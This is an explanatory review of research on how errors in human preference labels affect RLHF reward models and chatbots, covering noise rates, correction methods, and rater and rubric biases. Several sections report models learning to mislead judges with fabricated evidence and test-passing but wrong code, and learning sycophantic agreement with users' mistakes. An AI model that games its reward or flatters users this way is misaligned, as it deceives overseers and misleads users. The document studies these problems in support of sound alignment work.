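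That description is too generous, because a reward model that guesses is right half the time. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 90% of it means falling to 63%, which loses 7 of the 20 points by which it had beaten guessing. The lowest share of best accuracy kept was 78.9%, for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. This implies that the model had lost much of what it had learned.

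The models' confidence fell more clearly than their accuracy. As the share of flipped labels rose, the predicted probability that the preferred answer would win moved towards 50%, as the formula implies. On one dataset, the average mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual results fell from 0.183 with no flips to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped. A smaller mismatch does not necessarily mean a better model because, as Shen and colleagues point out, a model that always predicts the average would have no mismatch at all.

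### Stable accuracy and worse answers

The two papers disagree less than their summaries suggest. Both find fairly small losses when the error rate is below 30%. Gao and colleagues warn in their abstract that a ten-point rise in the error rate can lower the win rate by 30 points, but that happens at higher error rates. Most of the remaining difference comes from what the papers measured.

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and random errors leave that order mostly intact. Reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher the score is, because it balances the score against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the best balance, training multiplies the odds of the model giving A instead of B by

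$$\exp\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Take a model that was equally likely to give either answer, and set $\beta$ to 1. With the real gap of 2.20, it gives A 90% of the time. With the gap of 1.05 left by 20% errors, it gives A only 74% of the time. The reward model ranks the pair correctly in both cases, so its accuracy is unchanged, but the chatbot now gives the worse answer more than twice as often.

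A developer that noticed this could weaken the penalty, but the penalty guards against answers that the reward model overrates, and noisy labels make such answers more common.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much damage noisy labels can do even when only the order of the reward model's scores matters. In one test, a model wrote 20 answers to a prompt, a reward model picked the best, and GPT-5 compared that pick with the model's default answer. With a small model, Qwen-3-1.7B, and the original HH-RLHF labels, the pick won 63.4% of the time. After the researchers flipped 40% of the labels, it won only 43.9% of the time, so using the reward model gave worse results than keeping the default answer. With a larger model, Llama-3.2-3B, the win rate fell less, from 80.0% to 69.7%.

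### Clear-cut and subtle preferences

Models can learn some preferences from data with labelling errors much more easily than others. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses this mathematically for DPO and related methods. It treats each example as a point in the model's internal representation, with two clusters of points that call for opposite choices. If the clusters are tight and far apart, and there are enough examples, the trained model makes almost no mistakes until the error rate $e$ gets close to 50%. If the clusters overlap, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2e)^2$, the same factor as in the simple calculation.

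They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on question sets Anthropic had written to reveal a model's tendencies, with up to half of the labels flipped. One set concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and the model's representations of the two kinds of example were fairly close together. The other concerned "acausal trades", an idea from decision theory, and the representations were more than three times as far apart. Accuracy on the acausal trades set held until a larger share of the labels was wrong, while accuracy on the safety set soon began to fall steadily. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions separated the examples better and coped better with errors, while a smaller model did worse at both.

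These choices are clearer than most that raters face. The mathematics covers only short training runs on a fixed dataset, and it assumes that errors are either independent or more likely on close calls. Within those limits, the result suggests that a few careless raters do little harm on a project where the better answer is obvious. They would do more harm on a specialist project. For example, two chemistry answers that differ by one wrong step may look nearly identical to the model, even if every chemist would choose the same one.

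### Training methods that tolerate errors

Developers can also adjust training to account for labelling errors. Each method of doing this requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed, since the labels don't show which ones are wrong.

Gao and colleagues tried removing pairs of answers that the judge model had scored almost equally. This helped when errors were concentrated in close calls, even though a strict enough filter removed more than half of the pairs. It didn't help with random flips, which are as common on obvious pairs as on close ones. Raters who click without reading cause this sort of error, so dropping close calls won't get rid of those errors. The developer or vendor would have to find the careless raters, for instance with gold tasks, and remove their work. The experiment was also unrealistically favorable to the filter, because the filter used scores from the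 same judge that defined the right answers.

Wang and colleagues instead work backwards through the flip formula to allow for errors in the recorded choices. In ordinary reward-model training, the more a recorded choice contradicts the model's current scores, the harder it pulls on those scores. If A leads B by 4 and a rater picked B, the pull is 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. With an assumed error rate of 20%, their method reduces the pull to about 0.05, because a choice that contradicts such a large lead is probably a mistake. If A leads by only 1, the method reduces the pull from 0.73 to 0.33.

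They applied the same correction to DPO. The table gives the win rates for Llama-3.2-3B on HH-RLHF, against the same model before preference training.

| Training method | Original labels | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Corrected reward model | 81.4% | 78.9% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Corrected DPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

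The correction helped DPO a great deal. It helped the reward model only slightly, except on Reddit summaries with 40% of the labels flipped, where it raised the win rate from 69.1% to 77.5%. Other error-tolerant versions of DPO did nearly as well. Dr.DPO averaged 85.3% across both datasets, compared with 85.9% for the corrected method, but did better on the summaries with 40% of the labels flipped. rDPO averaged 84.7%, but it needs an accurate estimate of the error rate.

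Wang and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method needs only an upper limit on the error rate. If the developer assumes 40% errors and the real figure is 10%, the method should still find the right preferences. But the proof assumes that every pair has one right answer on which all careful raters would agree. Real preferences often aren't like that. Suppose there are no errors, and 70% of raters honestly prefer A. A developer that assumed 20% errors would train the model as if about 83% preferred A, since

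$$\frac{0.7 - 0.2}{1 - 2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.83$$

If the method assumed a 40% error rate, it would treat any majority of 60% or more as unanimous. It would remove the minority's opinion from the training signal as if it were a labelling mistake.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, assume that similar answers deserve similar scores. Their method, SelectiveRM, compares each rating with the scores the reward model gives to similar answers. It then ignores the worst-fitting ratings, up to a share that the developer sets to the estimated error rate. With 20% of labels flipped, SelectiveRM reduced the reward model's average squared error by 11% to 36% on three datasets. The benefit was smaller when the researchers used the reward models to train a chatbot based on Qwen2.5-7B. On one test of resistance to harmful requests, the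 share of safe answers rose from 72.7% to 74.5%.

The assumption behind SelectiveRM makes sense for scattered errors, because a randomly flipped label is likely to conflict with the labels on similar answers. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail when errors follow a pattern. Raters who all submit one chatbot's judgments would probably rate similar answers alike, so the method would keep their ratings. It could also discard the rating of an expert who noticed a mistake that everyone else had missed, because that rating wouldn't fit with the others.

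### Estimates of errors in public datasets

How much these methods matter depends on how many labels are wrong. Researchers often estimate 20–40%, a range Gao and colleagues took from earlier studies, but those studies mostly measured how often a rater or model disagreed with some reference judgment. For example, crowdworkers disagreed in 19–37% of cases on one set of chatbot answers.

For HH-RLHF, Im and Li cite estimates of about 25–30% label noise. Pan and colleagues ran the dataset through Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels at odds with a model's predictions, and it flagged 125,334 of 321,600 items (39%). They describe these items only as "potentially" noisy, so the 39% is not a confirmed error rate.

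The number of items, 321,600, suggests a problem with the method, because it is roughly twice the number of training pairs in HH-RLHF (about 161,000). Pan and colleagues don't explain this step, but they probably ran Cleanlab on each answer separately, labelled as either "preferred" or "rejected". If so, many of the flags would be false. A good answer can be rejected because the other answer in the pair is better, and without that other answer to compare, Cleanlab might well flag the "rejected" label as an error.

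Their results for other datasets support the same conclusion. In HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, they used labels based on a score or severity level for each answer, and Cleanlab flagged between 1.4% and 6.1% of them. In HH-RLHF and SHP (a collection of preferences between Reddit replies), the original labels came from comparisons, and Cleanlab flagged 39% and 48%. People may be more careless when they compare answers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

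The accuracy figures from Shen and colleagues are also evidence against taking the 39% literally. If 39% of HH-RLHF's labels were random flips, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of the labels held back for testing. But one of their models kept 78.9% of its best accuracy after they flipped another 30% of the training labels. If that model still did no worse than guessing, which would be 50% accurate, its best accuracy was at least 63%. This is only slightly above 61%, but it suggests an error rate below 39%.

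Raters can disagree without making mistakes, so even a perfect count of disagreements wouldn't measure errors. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's screened raters would fit a 16% error rate if every comparison had one right answer, but it would fit equally well if nobody made a mistake and 84% of raters honestly preferred one answer while 16% preferred the other. Both cases give a recorded share of 84% in the flip formula, so we can't distinguish them from the labels alone.

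Some of the disagreement in a dataset like HH-RLHF surely reflects real differences of opinion. When a user asks how to comfort a grieving friend, one rater may prefer a list of suggestions and another a few warm sentences. A developer could separate opinion from error by asking the same raters the same questions again a few weeks later. Careless raters would often contradict themselves, while people with a settled preference would mostly repeat it.

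### Artificial errors as a substitute for real ones

In all five papers, the researchers created the errors themselves. None of them trained a model on ratings from people known to have clicked at random, shared an account or copied a chatbot. Artificial errors are useful because researchers know exactly how many there are and can compare the same data with and without them. But these experiments mostly flip each label independently, while real carelessness comes from particular people on particular tasks.

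Suppose chemistry makes up a tenth of a dataset, and the vendor gives all of it to people who know no chemistry and guess. Half of the chemistry labels are wrong and all the labels for other subjects are right, so the overall error rate is only 5%. The model would learn nothing about which chemistry answers are better, although a developer would expect hardly any harm at that error rate based on the experiments with random flips. A test that covered all subjects might barely show the problem.

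A developer that has dismissed raters for cheating could measure the damage directly if the vendor can identify their work. It could train one reward model on the dismissed raters' ratings and another on the same number of trusted raters' ratings of the same pairs, then compare the two models on questions that specialists have answered. Doing this separately for raters who clicked at random and raters who used a chatbot would show whether artificially flipped labels are a fair substitute for either kind of cheating.

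## What systematic labelling errors do to training

Suppose careful raters prefer a correct, hedged answer to a confident wrong one 80% of the time, but 40% of the raters on a project can't check the facts. If that 40% choose at random, the correct answer still wins 68% of comparisons. If they always choose the confident answer, the correct one wins only 48%, and the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher.

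Let $p$ be the share of careful raters who choose the correct answer, $s$ the share of raters who can't check, and $q$ the chance that a rater who can't check chooses it anyway. The correct answer then wins this share of comparisons:

$$(1-s)\,p + s\,q$$

Random choice means that $q$ is 0.5, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. Always choosing the confident answer means that $q$ is 0, which leaves 0.48. Random errors can only pull a majority towards 50%, as the formula for flipped labels showed, but a shared preference can push it below 50%. In this example, that happens once more than 37.5% of raters always choose the confident answer, or more than half if they choose it only four times in five.

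When each rater has a 48% chance of choosing the correct answer in a pair, collecting more ratings makes the majority label less accurate. The correct answer would get a majority of 100 ratings about 31% of the time, and almost never a majority of 10,000. Even taking the majority of three raters lowers accuracy from 48% to 47%, though it raises accuracy from 68% to 76% when each rater has a 68% chance of being right.

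Measuring agreement between raters wouldn't expose the problem either. Raters who always choose the confident answer would agree with a randomly chosen colleague 52% of the time, and careful raters only 49%, so a vendor that dismissed people for low agreement might dismiss its careful raters first.

A systematic error can also spread from one subject to another. If chemistry raters usually prefer the more confidently worded answer, the reward model may also give confident history answers higher scores, even if the history raters were careful.

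### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether confident wording misleads people. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some and cautious in others. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality, another marked specific errors, and a third judged how assertive each answer sounded. The researchers themselves also checked 300 answers for each type of error.

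Crowdworkers missed some of the factual errors that the researchers found, and missed more in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, probably because the cautious answers were shorter. The crowdworkers, however, reported more errors in the cautious answers. This comparison excludes refusals, which the cautious instructions made much more common.

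Scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation. That doesn't prove that confident wording raised the quality scores, because better answers may also sound more confident. Other results suggest how a wrong answer could score well. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Crowdworkers also rated answers as less factual when those answers were paired with the wrong question, although they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the question. They had probably formed a poor impression of the whole answer.

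The evidence that this affects trained models is weaker. Meta trained Llama 2 on a large amount of human preference data, and it sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere at the same quality score. But the two models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

### Wrong answers that people approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after training. One model answered questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer. Another wrote short programs. The researchers gave 35 people from Upwork three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more when they were right.

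The reward for the reading task came either from people's judgments of similar arguments or from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The table shows how often judges approved wrong answers on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

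| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models barely became more accurate. In the first reading experiment, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time after the models' training, which is worse than guessing. The judges still used their full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on each program than before, so they hadn't become lazier.

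The trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. Yet the trained model's program passed every test a judge tried, while the original failed the first one.

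When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment didn't directly test training on hurried ratings like those reported by Google's contractors, because the judges with three or ten minutes only assessed the finished models. The people whose judgments supplied the first reward for the reading task had no time limit, so giving raters more time may not be enough. Its models were also small and are now old. Still, the result suggests that a developer that evaluates its model with the same sort of people whose approval it trained for could mistake better persuasion for progress.

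### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when the model should correct them. Raters who reward agreement could cause it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for this in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. It used GPT-4 to describe how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won. But even the most influential features changed an answer's chance of winning by only about six percentage points, and raters rewarded truthfulness too.

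They also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and compared answers that persuasively agreed with answers that corrected the user. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing answer, but for the most difficult misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The researchers had selected unusually persuasive agreeing answers, so these rates don't apply to ordinary conversations.

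Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such preferences affect training. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one matter directly. If raters prefer the agreeing answer with probability $P$, the reward model favors agreement on average when

$$\text{average of } \log\frac{P}{1-P} > 0$$

This assumes plenty of data and raters whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. Strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Suppose raters prefer agreement by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer correction by 95 to 5 in the tenth. The average log-odds in favor of agreement are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 ≈ −0.11, so the reward model scores correction higher on average even though raters prefer agreement in most pairs.

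Reinforcement learning can then turn a modest preference into a large change in behavior. For example, suppose a model endorses a user's mistake 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and the reward model scores endorsements one point higher than corrections. If training finds the best balance between reward and a penalty of strength 1 for departing from the original model, the endorsement rate rises to 54%. With half that penalty, it rises to 76%.

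Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement with the user's mistake on those questions and reduced it on the others. A developer that optimized a model against these reward models would therefore make it worse on a large minority of questions, even though the reward models favored correction more often.

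### Later evidence on sycophancy

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that raters are less to blame. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with the user is often the right response. The Meta researchers had a language model judge how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They then took the share of comparisons in which the winning answer agreed more than the losing one and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

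| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and some of it comes from cases where the answer was right to agree. A reward model could still learn from these cases that agreement is good in general, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on the comparisons to test this.

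The difference between datasets suggests that rewarding sycophancy is not a fixed human weakness. Community Alignment recruited people from five countries to study differences in values, while Chatbot Arena's users vote on answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more, because they share any mistaken belief in the prompt. The high figure for invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena fits this, but the datasets differ in too many ways to confirm it. If the conjecture is right, Project Lily's contractors should reward agreement less, since they rate replies to other people.

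In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. They measured whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions and gave flattering advice. Before preference training, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

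This is good evidence that preference ratings didn't cause most of the sycophancy in these models. Human feedback may still have contributed, because the earlier training included example answers, and contractors write those too. In this case, other AI models had generated many of the examples, and those models had gone through preference training, so some of the sycophancy may have come indirectly from raters. The three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

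Shapira and colleagues propose correcting for sycophancy during training by subtracting just enough from the score of answers that endorse a false belief to stop such answers becoming more common. If endorsing the user's mistake earns one extra point, the correction might be one point. This is difficult because developers must reliably detect endorsement and know which of their users' beliefs are false.

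### Conditions that many raters share

These errors come from ordinary human tendencies, so they can occur without subcontracting. The contracting chain could strengthen them by putting many raters under the same conditions, such as one vendor's time limit.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress could have a similar effect. Someone who spends the morning labelling violent content might respond differently to warm, comforting answers in the afternoon, and so might their colleagues. The paper includes no data to test this hypothesis. To test it, a developer would need records of what raters had worked on and for how long, and vendors may not pass these on.

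Shared conditions also make a large number of ratings less informative than it looks. If the errors in $n$ ratings have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is only as precise as that of this many independent ratings:

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the errors in 1,000 ratings have a pairwise correlation of just 0.05, the ratings carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. A second vendor with different rules might therefore add more information than another thousand raters from the first vendor.

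### Secret chatbot use and model collapse

Secret chatbot use also leads many raters to make the same errors, and some news reports link it to model collapse. The best-known evidence for collapse comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), who published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* in Nature. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text produced by the previous one. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

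In another version of the experiment, they kept 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, and the models got only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that collapse didn't occur when they added each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing it. In a simple mathematical model of the process, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If the data accumulate, the error after $n$ generations is multiplied by only

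$$1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}$$

This comes to about 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65.

Contractors' use of chatbots is unlikely to cause full model collapse, because developers keep at least some of their human-written text and ratings don't add text to the training data. The more likely danger is that developers will mistake a chatbot's preferences for human ones.

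### Why developers use AI feedback on purpose

Developers often choose AI feedback themselves, which may make this danger seem small. Anthropic trained Claude 2's reward model on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness, according to Sharma and colleagues. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained one summarization model on AI preferences and another on human ones. People preferred the first model's summaries to those of a model without preference training 71% of the time, and the second model's 73% of the time. They had no overall preference between the two. Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to consider feedback from AI or explicit rules, since it could avoid raters' preference for agreement.

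If chatbots are this good, a rater who secretly uses one might improve the data. A rater who guesses at a chemistry question is right half the time, while a chatbot might be right 80% of the time. The developer could have bought the chatbot's judgment directly for less than a cent, but its model wouldn't necessarily be worse.

A developer that uses AI feedback openly can choose the model, write its instructions and compare its judgments with those of specialists. It can then use those judgments only where they are reliable, or give them less weight. It can't do any of this with AI feedback that it believes is human. It doesn't know which chatbot a rater used, and different raters may have used different ones. A rater might even have used an older version of the model being trained, in which case the model would learn from its own earlier mistakes.

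Secret use also makes it harder to find out whether AI feedback is any good. Suppose a chatbot agrees with honest raters 70% of the time. If 40% of the "human" ratings are copies of the chatbot's, the developer will measure

$$0.6 \times 70\% + 0.4 \times 100\% = 82\%$$

and might replace its raters because the chatbot seems to match them so well. This doesn't undermine the result from Lee and colleagues, whose human preference data dated from before ChatGPT, but it is a problem for comparisons that rely on newer ratings.

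The damage may be greatest in evaluation. Suppose honest testers prefer an old model to a new one 60% of the time, because the new one makes more confident mistakes, while a chatbot biased toward confident answers picks the new model 80% of the time. If half of the testers secretly submit the chatbot's choices as their own, the new model wins 60% of the comparisons and the developer may release it. The new model would appear better even if only a little over a quarter of the testers did this.

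Software that looks for bad labels, such as the Cleanlab program that Pan and colleagues used, could miss a bias that a chatbot applies consistently.

### Errors in a rubric

One bad criterion in a rubric affects every answer graded with it, even if the graders make no mistakes, and generating more answers won't correct the error.

The effect of a bad criterion can grow as the model improves. Many developers train by generating a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforcing those that score above the group's average. In a common version of this method, the training divides each score's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

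$$\text{strength of reinforcement} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{group average}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Suppose a rubric has nine good criteria and one bad one, each worth a point. Early in training, four answers might score 10, 8, 4 and 2. The standard deviation is about 3.2, so the point for the bad criterion is worth about 0.3 standard deviations. Later, all four answers might meet every good criterion while only two meet the bad one, so the bad criterion determines which answers the training reinforces. The scores are then 10, 10, 9 and 9, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the same point is worth two standard deviations.

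Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what happens when rubrics unintentionally reward agreement. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to write rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the social harmony rubric rewarded answers for avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with the rubric and another with a rubric that favored the opposite value.

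After 1,000 training steps, the models whose rubrics promoted the values agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the models with opposite rubrics. The gap was 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. For supportiveness, the gap reached 6 points.

These effects are small, and the researchers chose values because they were likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, some rubrics increased it and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a rubric can sound reasonable and still reward the wrong behavior, but not how often paid specialists make such mistakes, because a model wrote the rubrics.

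A false expert could do more damage by writing rubrics than by rating answers. Someone who doesn't know chemistry might require a step that a correct solution doesn't need, and the model would lose points whenever it rightly left that step out. But a rubric is much easier to inspect than a rater's reasons for choosing an answer. A chemist could check ten criteria before training starts, in far less time than it would take to check every answer graded with them.

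### Deliberately bad ratings

Someone who wants to harm a model can deliberately give bad ratings, as one contractor told Cox they had sometimes done. On a large project, one person is unlikely to achieve much this way. If one rater in 300 always picks the worse answer and everyone does the same amount of work, the margins of other raters' majorities shrink by less than 1%, but if that person is one of only five specialists on a subject, the margins shrink by 40%.

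Deliberate errors are more dangerous when they consistently bias ratings in one direction or are concentrated on one topic. Concentrated errors can outnumber the honest ratings on that topic while making up a tiny share of the whole dataset, so developers need separate tests for sensitive subjects.

Developers can limit the damage without knowing anyone's motives. They can cap the share of ratings on each topic that comes from one person, have unrelated raters re-rate a sample of the work, and keep some test questions away from the vendor that supplies the training data. The cap depends on reliable identity checks, because someone who controls several accounts can exceed it unnoticed.
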